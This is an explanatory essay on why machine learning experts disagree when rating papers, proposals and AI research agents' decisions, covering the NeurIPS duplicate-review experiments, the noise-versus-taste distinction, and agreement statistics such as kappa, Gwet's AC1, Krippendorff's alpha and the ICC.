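# Why machine learning experts disagree about research directions: rating error or differing taste

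## What experts rate and how two ratings can differ

Machine learning experts rate conference papers, proposals and, more recently, the choices that AI systems make while running research projects on their own. They often disagree. Some of that disagreement is error, meaning that a rater would take the score back after a proper second look. Experts can also disagree without either being in error, because two competent people can read the same evidence and want different research done.

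In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an AI agent has a week to answer a research question and starts with its most ambitious idea. It runs one small test, finds a weak effect, and drops the whole line of experiments for something safer. Two experts read the project's record and rate the decision to switch from 1 to 5. One gives it a 2 and the other a 4.

The two ratings could differ for several reasons. The expert who gave the 4 may have misread the log and missed that the test used only twenty examples. The expert who gave the 2 may rate everything harshly. One of them may have been tired by the fortieth decision of the day. They may also expect different results from the abandoned experiments, if one thinks a bigger test would have found the effect and the other thinks it would have found nothing again. Or they may agree on all of that and still weigh novelty against tractability (the chance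 of making progress with the time and money available) differently.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked authors of those papers to grade the results. One agent planned to show that traits in a language model's persona carry over to behaviors outside the training, but dropped the claim after an early test found no effect. It had budgeted 42 hours for open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. The human authors rejected both agents' papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about why the agents got stuck. Some saw a lack of creativity, while others saw "epistemic lock-in", roughly an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

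The graders in that study, though, scored finished papers rather than individual decisions. Expert grades of individual decisions in an agent's log are still scarce. Most of the evidence comes from ratings of papers and proposals, so applying it to agents' decisions is an inference.

### Agents, logs and taste

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads, writes code, runs it, looks at the output and picks the next step. The agent log records what it did and decided. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking automated judgments of agents, uses "trajectory" for much the same thing, an ordered list of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. A log of several days' work is long and easy to misread.

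Research taste is the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, uses similar wording and credits the idea to Richard Hamming. Other definitions are broader. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes interpreting results, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes knowing "when an approach is a dead end". The narrower definition covers the opening case, because the results that matter there are those the dropped experiments would have produced.

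Nobody has those results for an abandoned line of experiments, because the experiments that would have shown whether the agent was right to drop it never ran. A coding task, by contrast, comes with tests. Kanke got round this by having a separate agent attempt all 415 experiments that the research agents had proposed, including the ones they ranked last. That is practical when each experiment gets at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, but much less so when every alternative in a week-long project takes another week to run. Even in Kanke's study, three language models still had to judge whether each result was worth having.

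So people rely on experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. They acknowledge that on tasks this hard to verify, human judgment has to stand in for the ground truth, and that humans often disagree about it.

### The score as a sum

It helps to write a score as a sum of five terms:

score = overall mean + shared quality of the item + leniency of the rater + stable preference of this rater for this item + passing error

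The overall mean is the average score over all raters and items. Shared quality is how far above or below that mean raters in general put an item. Leniency is a rater's tendency to score everything high or low. A rater's score for an item can still differ from the sum of these three. Stable preference is the part of that difference, tied to the item or its kind, that would recur if the rater judged the item again, and passing error is the rest.

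We can put made-up numbers on the opening case. The overall mean is 3, and experts in general think slightly well of the agent's decision, which adds 0.2. The first expert is harsh (−0.6), dislikes cutting losses (−0.5) and is having a slightly bad day (−0.1), so the score is 2. The second is a little generous (+0.3), approves of cutting losses (+0.3) and is in a good mood (+0.2), so the score is 4. The mean and the shared quality cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining gap of 2 points consists of 0.9 from leniency, 0.8 from stable preference and 0.3 from passing error.

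Many other sets of numbers would also give a 2 and a 4, and leniency could explain all of the gap or none of it. Two scores on one item aren't enough to estimate each term separately, which takes many items and repeated ratings.

The second term, shared quality, is only what raters have in common, which may not be the truth. If every expert in a field overrates flashy ideas, that overrating becomes part of shared quality and is indistinguishable from merit.

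### Noise or taste

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, a book about professionals who give different answers to the same problem, have their own names for the last three terms. Leniency is "level noise". Stable preference is the stable part of "pattern noise". Passing error is "occasion noise", which comes from things like fatigue and time pressure. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer doctors, set out the book's arithmetic:

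mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias here is the average error, the part that raters share. System noise is all the unwanted variation between their ratings, and occasion noise counts as part of pattern noise.

Noise in ratings can be large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a typical performance rating relates to the employee's performance. The rest reflects how generous the rater is, what sort of day it was, and how the rater responds to that particular employee. People's answers vary even on commonsense questions. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that noise in the human labels could shift the estimated performance of systems like ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

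But the book defines noise as unwanted variability, so people have to decide whether stable preference counts as noise, and no measurement can settle that. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the concept is for organizations that want to speak with one voice, such as an insurer whose underwriters should quote similar prices. He said variety is welcome elsewhere, for example in film criticism, where "You don't want all your film reviewers to be identical".

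In *A noise audit of the peer review of a scientific article*, Bonavia and Marin-Garcia (2023) argue that disagreement between reviewers is error rather than differing taste. Two specialists may like different paintings, they say, but should agree on what a painting would sell for, and judging a manuscript is like setting that price. They sent one manuscript, which their journal had already accepted, to 18 reviewers who didn't know about the acceptance. Thirteen recommended accepting it or asking for minor changes, three wanted major changes, and two wanted to reject it.

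They seem right that it's unfair for the outcome to depend on which reviewers an author happens to draw. The analogy is weaker, because a painting eventually sells for some price, so an appraiser can be wrong about it, but it's far from obvious that a research direction has a comparable value. The reviewers' detailed answers hint at the difference. All 18 agreed that the manuscript gave its full search strategy, but on whether it explained why a new study was needed, nine said yes, seven said only marginally, and two said not at all. The pattern isn't entirely consistent, since they also split on whether the manuscript specified and justified the time period it covered. Because each reviewer gave one verdict on one manuscript, the study can't show whether the five dissenters were harsh, tired, or using a different standard.

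Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, had far more data, with 239,521 ratings by 12,649 experts on H1 Connect, a site where specialists recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. The specialists also tag each paper, for instance as a technical advance or as good for teaching. Ward and colleagues used a model that let each expert weight such attributes differently, and these differences accounted for 49.5% of the variance in ratings. Differences in how harshly experts rate overall accounted for 11.5%, and the papers and their journals together for 7%. When the researchers shuffled the attributes at random, the 49.5% fell to 0.6%, so the result is not explained by a flexible model fitting noise.

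"The problem is noise, not bias", they conclude. Yet an expert who consistently values technical advances over teaching value is showing taste rather than making an error. The exact percentages also need some care, because the same experts chose both the tags and the ratings, and because the site covers only recommended papers, which probably differ less in quality than raw submissions would.

Stable preference mixes expectations with values. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of medical studies, separates predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones. Many predictions can't be checked in practice, because no doctor can go back and give the same patient the other treatment. A grade for dropping a line of experiments contains both kinds of judgment. If two experts differ over what a bigger test would have shown, one of them is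 closer to the truth, even if nobody ever finds out which. There may be no right answer when they differ over how much novelty is worth. Both differences can last for years, and the score model puts them in the same term.

### Two meanings of "noise"

Even people who set taste aside use "noise" to mean two different things. One is passing error, where the same rater would rate the same log differently on another day. The other is correctable error, where the rater misread something or missed a fact, and would withdraw the rating when corrected. Correctable error may persist when the rater rates the log again.

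Suppose an expert reads a column of the log as accuracy, where higher is better, when it reports loss, where lower is better. The expert gives the agent's decision a 2, then makes the same mistake a month later and gives it a 2 again. Researchers who only repeated the ratings would take this for a stable preference, although the expert would change the score if a colleague pointed out the mistake. Conversely, an expert who wavers between 3 and 4 may give a 3 today and a 4 next week without making a mistake either time.

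| | Rater would withdraw it when corrected | Rater would stand by it |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes on a second try** | Skims past the sample size when tired | Wavers between 3 and 4 and would defend either |
| **Comes back on a second try** | Takes loss for accuracy every time | Would pay for the long shot every time |

The literature on data labeling conflates the two senses. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes label noise as a mismatch between a rater's reported label and true internal judgment. Among the causes it lists both fatigue, which is temporary, and lack of expertise, which mostly isn't. The expert with the wrong column doesn't fit this description, because that expert faithfully reports an internal judgment that rests on a mistake. The paper also describes a rival model in which every label is a valid, noise-free judgment from a population whose members differ.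 That model fits the expert who likes long shots, but it can't account for the wrong column.

Passing error shows up when a rater scores the same item again without remembering the first score, while correctable error shows up when someone points out the facts. Baig and colleagues tested roughly for the latter by having researchers score proposals alone from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. The discussions revealed plain misreadings as well as substantive disagreements about how well a technique would work. A revised score is evidence of an error but not proof, since people also give way to a confident partner. Wahid and colleagues warn that group discussion among doctors can spread mistakes in this way.

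### Agreement, reliability and validity

Three words for the quality of ratings sound interchangeable and aren't.

Agreement is how often raters give the same score, or how close their scores are. For example, when the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them, as Kirgis and colleagues recount.

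Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. If the terms in the score model are unrelated, reliability is the variance of shared quality divided by the total variance. In the simplest model that Ward and colleagues fitted, papers accounted for 18% of the variance and the experts' severity for 26%, so a single rating had a reliability of about 0.18.

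High agreement doesn't guarantee reliability. Two experts could grade twenty decisions and each give one decision a 3 and the rest a 4. If they give the 3 to different decisions, they agree on 18 of 20, or 90%, but their scores are useless for telling a good decision from a bad one. Experts can also put decisions in exactly the same order without agreeing on any score, as when one gives three decisions a 1, a 2 and a 3 and the other gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5.

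Validity is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. Two experts who both reward agents for tidy, well-written logs could agree closely and rank the agents consistently, even though they are grading how well the logs are written.

Agreement between experts can't establish that their ratings are valid, because comparing the ratings doesn't reveal errors the experts share. That requires evidence from outside the ratings. Jaffe and Sherburn raise this objection to the test by Baig and colleagues, which scores models against expert preferences rather than actual outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn's own test measures how much computing a model's chosen experiments need to reach the best human expert's score on the same problem. They can check against real outcomes only because the problem and the scoring method are fixed in advance, so their test doesn't measure whether the problem was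 worth working on.

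## What the NeurIPS experiments measured

NeurIPS has run two experiments in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. Both times, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These experiments are the most direct measurements available of how much a verdict on machine learning research depends on who reviews it.

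### The 2014 experiment

In 2014 the conference received 1,678 submissions. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of them at random to go through the whole review process twice. They split the reviewers at random into two groups. They divided the area chairs (senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision) by hand, so that both groups had experts in every topic. Authors knew that their paper was in the experiment and wrote a separate reply to each set of reviews. Four papers dropped out along the way, and Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the other 166:

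| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on about 37.5%, because the chance of the first accepting a paper and the second rejecting it would be 0.25 × 0.75, and the reverse is equally likely. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

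Before the results came out, Cortes guessed that the disagreement rate would be 25% and Lawrence guessed 20%, while the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. These guesses were roughly right, but many people were still surprised to hear that half of the accepted papers would have been different, even though that figure comes from the same table.

The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, although the reviewers didn't. Cortes and Lawrence had asked the chairs not to give these papers special treatment, but they can't rule out that the chairs were slightly kinder to them.

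### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122, and researchers often complained that reviewing had become noisier. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They picked 10% of the papers at random and gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then copied each paper and split these people at random between the two versions. This time the chairs did not tell the committees, and they gave the copies the ID numbers of withdrawn abstracts so that nobody could spot them.

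When the first reviews went out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration. Both committees accepted 99 of them and both rejected 462. One committee alone accepted 107, the other alone accepted 96, and authors withdrew the remaining 118 after seeing their reviews. The committees therefore disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0% of the 882. They accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, and two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1%.

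The 118 withdrawn papers count as agreement here, although neither committee decided on them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets 203 disagreements out of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Counting them as agreement is reasonable, because authors mostly withdraw papers with bad reviews, and both committees would probably have rejected most of the 118. But the 166 papers from 2014 had all completed the process, so 26.6% is the fairer figure to compare with that year's 25.9%. Without the withdrawn papers, the committees accepted 26.2% of papers in both years and disagreed about equally often.

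Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that reviewing became noisier as the conference grew. That seems right, though the 2014 experiment was small enough that they could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

Many of the 203 disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a step. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a rejection and an acceptance count as consistent whenever one of the two area chairs had marked the decision as movable towards the other. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees still reached opposite decisions, which is harder to explain by the paper being borderline.

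### Why half the list changes when most decisions agree

The 2021 committees made the same decision on 77% of papers, but a different committee would have rejected half of the papers that were accepted. Both figures come from the same 203 disagreements, but the first is calculated over all the papers and the second over only the accepted ones.

The two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers. Of these 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected. These 203 disagreements make up 23% of all 882 papers. The committees agreed so often mainly because most papers were rejected by both.

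Accept precision is the share of papers accepted by one committee that a second committee would also accept. If both committees accept papers at the same rate, then

accept precision = 1 − (disagreement rate) / (2 × acceptance rate)

For 2021 this comes to 1 − 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 49%. Random committees would have managed 22.7%, the same as their acceptance rate. In 2014 the two committees shared 22 papers out of lists of 44 and 43, so accept precision was 50.6%. (Confusingly, 50.6% is also the share of accepted papers that would have *changed* in 2021, as Huang points out.)

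Rejections look much more stable. A paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had only a 14.9% chance of being acceptable to the other, so about 85% of rejections would have stood. But random committees would have repeated 77% of their rejections, simply because they reject most papers. Whether we look at all decisions, at acceptances or at rejections, the committees got about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. (This is essentially kappa, agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible.)

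The figure for 2014 is very uncertain. Each committee accepted only about 43 of the duplicated papers, so a handful of different decisions would have moved accept precision by several points. Cortes and Lawrence put the standard error at about 8 points. Their Bayesian analysis of the counts in the table, which began with no preference among the possible outcomes, gave a range of roughly 38% to 62%, and they call the statistic unreliable. Still, the whole range is well above the 25% that random committees would achieve. Huang's interval for the larger 2021 experiment is narrower, at 43% to 55%.

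### Choosing only the best

The 2021 committees also picked a few accepted papers to highlight with a talk (an "oral") or a short presentation (a "spotlight"). The other accepted papers got only a poster. One committee picked 29 papers to highlight and the other picked 25, with 3 papers in common.

Beygelzimer and colleagues used these choices, and the area chairs' marks on borderline papers, to work out how agreement would have changed if the conference had been stricter or more lenient:

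| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Disagreement by chance | Accept precision | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 11% | 8% |
| Without the posters marked as droppable | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 37% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 49% | 35% |
| With the rejections marked as acceptable | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 57% | 35% |

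The committees were barely better than chance at choosing the very best papers. They agreed on about 95% of papers because they highlighted so few. Disagreement falls as the conference gets stricter, so someone who looked only at that column would wrongly think that the committees were best at this task.

Papers that one committee considered among the best at the conference were hardly more likely than ordinary posters to be accepted by the other. Of the 54 orals and spotlights on the two committees' lists, the other committee rejected 26 outright (48%), compared with 177 of 347 ordinary posters (51%).

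With only three shared papers, one or two more would have made the result look noticeably better. Random picks would have shared about 0.8 papers on average, and three or more about one time in twenty, so there was probably some real agreement. The people choosing orals and spotlights also looked beyond scores and considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which is arguably more a matter of taste than whether its proofs are correct. But the pattern doesn't depend only on orals and spotlights, since the improvement over chance had already dropped from 35% to 25% when the conference became moderately stricter.

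In the talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, Lawrence (2015) explains why strict selection has this effect. When a conference accepts few papers, many more papers could get in by mistake than deserve to get in. Quality also varies continuously, with no natural gap between acceptable and unacceptable papers. The cutoff often falls where many papers are close in quality, so a small difference of opinion is enough to change whether a paper is accepted.

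The experiments tested papers, not research directions. If the same holds for directions, two panels each asked for the best 3% of proposals would choose mostly different ones. Either list could still be good, because there may be many more good directions than places on it. But one panel's top choice is weak evidence that the direction is better than those ranked just below it.

Experts who look for rare problems may have the same difficulty. Reviewers in 2021 could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, and again the two groups had only 3 papers in common.

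### Scores, discussion and single reviewers

Reviewers' scores carry more information than accept or reject decisions, which treat a paper that just misses the cutoff the same as a terrible one. In 2014 the correlation between the two committees' average scores for a paper was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. In 2021 it was 0.575 for reviewers' initial scores and 0.586 for their final scores, after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the paper.

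The small size of that last increase bears on whether disagreement is correctable error. If many reviewers had misread papers at first and then corrected their scores after replies and discussion, the two committees' scores for the same paper should have moved closer together than they did. There may have been few such mistakes, discussion may have failed to bring them out, or reviewers may have recognized them without changing their scores, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

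Reviewers within a committee can converge much more. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during replies and discussion in 2025, among papers that weren't withdrawn. Most of the scores that changed were low ones that went up. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated these changes without giving reviewers any new information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more afterwards, but the share of accepted papers that would be in the top 32% given many independent reviews fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation shows that reviewers can come to agree without getting any closer to what a wider group of experts would think. It doesn't show that discussion made ICLR's decisions worse, because real replies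 contain information.

The NeurIPS correlations are for averages of several reviews, and one expert's score is much less reliable than an average. The Spearman–Brown formula converts between the two. If *r* is the correlation between two committees' average scores and each average is over *k* reviewers, then

reliability of a single score = r / (k − (k − 1)r)

Huang infers from public copies of the 2021 reviews that papers usually had four reviewers. With four reviewers, the correlation of 0.586 implies a reliability of about 0.26 for a single reviewer, and with three it implies 0.32. This means that about a quarter to a third of the variation in individual scores reflects something about the paper that other reviewers would also see. Cortes and Lawrence got a higher figure, about half, from a model of the 2014 scores, after removing differences in reviewers' leniency.

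A committee's decision is even less like a single expert's rating. Three or four people write reviews, read the authors' reply and discuss the paper. An area chair weighs the reviews, a senior area chair compares the paper with other borderline cases, and the conference can accept only a limited number of papers. Some of these steps average out individual quirks, while others add new ones, such as the area chair's taste.

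Authors also didn't always treat the two copies of a paper equally. In 2021 the program chairs asked them to answer both sets of reviews independently, but some admitted that they would write a detailed reply only where their scores were higher. For 50 papers, the authors commented on the better-scoring copy and ignored the other. The conference accepted only two of those 50, so they can account for only a few of the 203 disagreements. Smaller differences in effort are harder to count. Committees also accepted duplicated papers less often than other papers (22.7% against 25.8%), and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the authors' behavior may be why.

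The main obstacle to separating error from taste is that the second committee was made up of different people, so leniency, stable preferences and passing errors all varied at once. Nobody sent a paper back to the same committee a few months later to see how much of the disagreement would remain. The experiments therefore measure only the total disagreement, and their results are compatible with almost any split between error and taste.

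### Later conferences and other fields

No machine learning conference has repeated the experiment since. Huang, writing in October 2026, still lists 2014 and 2021 as the only direct measurements. Conferences are instead running experiments on what happens when reviewers use language models. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that ICML randomly assigned some of its reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy that allowed limited help, and that the assigned policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. NeurIPS set up a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without a language model. Neither experiment has two committees judge the same paper.

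The only figures for recent years are estimates from statistical models. Huang fitted one such model to final ICLR scores and estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers in 2017–2025, with no clear trend. Huang also tested the model on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper. It predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates may be somewhat too low.

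Arbuzov and colleagues used the scores from before any discussion, and their results are more pessimistic. In their simulations, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers for ICLR 2023 but only 47% for ICLR 2027, whose first reviews came out in late 2026. Random selection would give 32%. ICLR was therefore about 36% of the way from chance to perfect agreement in 2023, much like NeurIPS, and 22% of the way for 2027. Most of the latest drop came from the review process, so a change in taste isn't needed to explain it. ICLR had fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale with four levels instead of six, which left many papers tied at the cutoff.

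Machine learning isn't unusual in how much its reviewers disagree. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of journals in many fields, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.40, and the average kappa was 0.17. Reliability tended to be lower in larger studies, and giving those studies more weight brought the average down to 0.23. The estimates of 0.26 to 0.32 for a NeurIPS reviewer lie between 0.23 and 0.34. The kappa of about 0.35 for NeurIPS committees is higher than the journals' 0.17, as expected, because it compares decisions that each draw on several reviews.

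Grant proposals are closer to research directions than papers are, because experts must judge the work before anyone has done it. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier estimates for a single reviewer of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder. These figures are about the same as those for papers, so experts agree about proposals roughly as much as they do about finished work.

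### From papers to agents' decisions

The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no judgment in which one answer is rare. If two experts each mark a few decisions in an agent log as serious mistakes, they will agree on most of the log even if they mark different decisions, just as the two experts in the earlier example agreed on 18 of 20 grades.

The amount of agreement at NeurIPS is a much less certain guide. By the time a paper reaches a conference, its authors have usually dropped the ideas that failed, rewritten the text several times and judged the result good enough to submit. An agent's decision on the third day of a project hasn't been through this polishing or selection, and the two differences probably push agreement in opposite directions.

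The lack of selection should make agreement higher. Some of an agent's decisions will be blunders, such as dropping an experiment because of a bug it failed to notice, and most experts who read the log carefully should rate those badly. Reliability depends on how much the items differ as well as on how much the raters disagree. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 to 0.22 between 2023 and 2025. It fell even though reviewers disagreed slightly less about any given paper, because the estimated variance between papers dropped by a third. A set of agent decisions that ranges from blunders to clever moves would have more variance between items, which would raise the correlation.

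Experts should agree less when they can't see results. A reviewer of a finished paper can see how the experiments turned out, but an expert rating the decision to run or drop them has to guess, and the log contains nothing to show whose guess is right. The figures for grant proposals suggest that the lack of results may not reduce agreement by much. However, a proposal is a polished document written to persuade reviewers, while a log may contain only a line or two on why the agent changed course.

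Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger, and the answer probably depends on which decisions are being rated. Experts may well agree more than NeurIPS reviewers do when they screen a log for blunders, and less when they choose between two sensible next steps. Decisions within a log are also connected, unlike separate papers. An expert who thinks the agent chose the wrong question on the first day may mark down everything that follows from it, so forty ratings of one log can provide much less independent evidence than ratings of forty papers.

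## Which agreement statistic fits which kind of rating

Suppose experts A and B each grade the same five agent decisions from 1 to 5. A gives 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and B gives 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. They never give the same grade, so their exact agreement is 0%. But B is always one point lower, so their grades have a perfect correlation of 1. Other standard statistics for the same grades are −0.25, 0.29, 0.65 and 0.72. These values differ because the statistics measure different things, and the right choice depends on the kind of rating and how it will be used.

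Most of these statistics share one basic form:

agreement beyond chance = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The result is 1 if the raters never disagree, 0 if they disagree as much as expected by chance, and negative if they disagree more than that. The statistics differ mainly in what counts as disagreement and what "chance" means.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

The simplest statistic for verdicts is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance, which is high when one answer is rare.

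Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance. If one rater says yes to a share *a* of the items and the other to a share *b*, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The two NeurIPS experiments show how this works. In 2014 the committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74.1%, and accepted 25.9% and 26.5% of them. Chance agreement is 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 0.613, so

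kappa = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

In 2021 the two committees agreed on 679 of 882 papers, or 77.0%, if withdrawn papers count as rejections by both. The acceptance rates of 23.4% and 22.1% give a chance agreement of 0.649, so kappa is about 0.34. Excluding the withdrawn papers lowers kappa to 0.31, which is the fairer comparison with the 0.33 from 2014.

The conference's organizers, Beygelzimer and colleagues, reported a "relative improvement over the random baseline" of 31% for 2014 and 35% for 2021, which is nearly the same quantity as kappa. Kappa can be rewritten as 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e), which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the chance disagreement, and the organizers calculated their improvement the same way. The only difference is that they used the average acceptance rate for both committees, which makes their statistic Scott's pi, while Cohen's kappa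 uses each committee's own rate. The two statistics are nearly equal when the committees accept papers at almost the same rate, and for 2021 both are about 0.345. The 31% for 2014 is a little low only because the organizers rounded the acceptance rate to 25%. With the actual average of 26.2%, it is 33%.

Kappa treats all disagreements alike. That is fine for verdicts, but it discards information when the ratings are grades, where a 1 against a 5 is a much larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. In the opening example, kappa is −0.25 because A and B never match, while chance alone would produce a match 20% of the time.

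### When nearly every verdict is the same

When nearly all the items get the same verdict, kappa can be low even if two raters agree on almost everything. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990.

The two experts described earlier agreed on 18 of 20 decisions because each marked down a single, different one. Two people who each mark down one decision at random will agree on an average of 90.5% of decisions (0.95² + 0.05²), slightly more than the experts' 90%, so kappa is −0.05. If the experts had used each verdict for half of the decisions and still agreed on 18, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases, including one where agreement is high and kappa is negative.

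Kappa may not be at fault here. The two experts found no bad decision in common, and a value near zero describes that well. It is a mistake, though, to read a low kappa as a sign that raters often disagree, or to compare kappas from two sets of decisions when mistakes are common in one and rare in the other. Kappa is also very unstable when mistakes are rare. If the experts had happened to flag the same decision as bad, it would have been 1 instead of −0.05.

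Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no verdicts it is

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of yeses. This can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as the verdicts become more lopsided, so AC1 stays close to percent agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses. The two scales aren't interchangeable, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", to AC1.

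AC1 is a poor choice when the rare verdict is the one that matters. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers to highlight, with 3 in common, which gives a kappa of 0.08 but an AC1 of 0.94. Committees that highlighted the same numbers of papers at random would also have had an AC1 of about 0.94, because they would have agreed not to highlight most papers.

For rare verdicts it's better to publish all four counts (both yes, both no, and each kind of split) along with the share of one rater's yeses that the other rater shares:

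shared yeses = 2 × (both yes) / (total yeses from both raters)

This is accept precision averaged over the two committees (11% for the highlighted papers).

### Ordered grades

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Each pair of grades gets a penalty, and then

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the gap between the two grades, and with quadratic weights, it is the square of the gap. A and B are always one point apart, so their average penalty is 1 under both. If B's grades were shuffled at random among the five decisions, the average gap would be 1.4 and the average squared gap would be 3.08. Linear weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/1.4 = 0.29, and quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.08 = 0.68.

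Those are very different numbers for the same grades, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the report states the weights. Quadratic weights penalize a four-point gap sixteen times as much as a one-point gap, so even frequent small disagreements lower kappa only slightly. Both kinds of weights also assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5, and both are meant for two raters who each grade every item.

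Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and doesn't need all of them to grade every item:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical grades, D_o is the average squared gap between grades that different raters gave to the same item. D_e is the same average over all pairs of grades in the dataset, regardless of rater or item. Items with only one grade drop out because there is no second grade to compare. For A and B, D_e is 2.87 and alpha is 0.65. Other versions of alpha measure gaps in ways that suit unordered categories or ordered grades with uneven steps.

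Alpha's main omission is who gave which grade. If experts disagree because one of them is harsh, alpha falls, but readers can't tell from alpha alone that harshness is the reason.

Gwet's AC2 extends AC1 to ordered grades. If p_a is the average credit for agreement (1 for an exact match, less for a near miss), then

AC2 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = [W / (q(q − 1))] × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

where q is the number of grades, W is the sum of the credits over all q × q combinations of grades, and π_k is the share of all ratings at grade *k*. With quadratic credits, A and B get 0.78. AC2 shares AC1's weakness. If nearly every decision gets a 3 or a 4, AC2 will be high whether or not the experts can tell a good decision from a bad one.

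### Numerical scores

The usual statistic for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It comes directly from the score model. Let V_items be the variance of shared quality, V_raters the variance of leniency, and V_rest the variance of everything else, meaning stable preference and passing error together. Then

absolute-agreement ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_rest)

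consistency ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_rest)

The absolute-agreement ICC counts differences in leniency as disagreement, while the consistency ICC ignores them. In the opening example, the five decisions have average grades of 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, with a variance of 1.3. The two experts have average grades of 3.4 and 2.4, with a variance of 0.5. The residual variance is zero because B's grades are exactly A's minus one. The consistency ICC is therefore 1.3 / 1.3 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.5) = 0.72.

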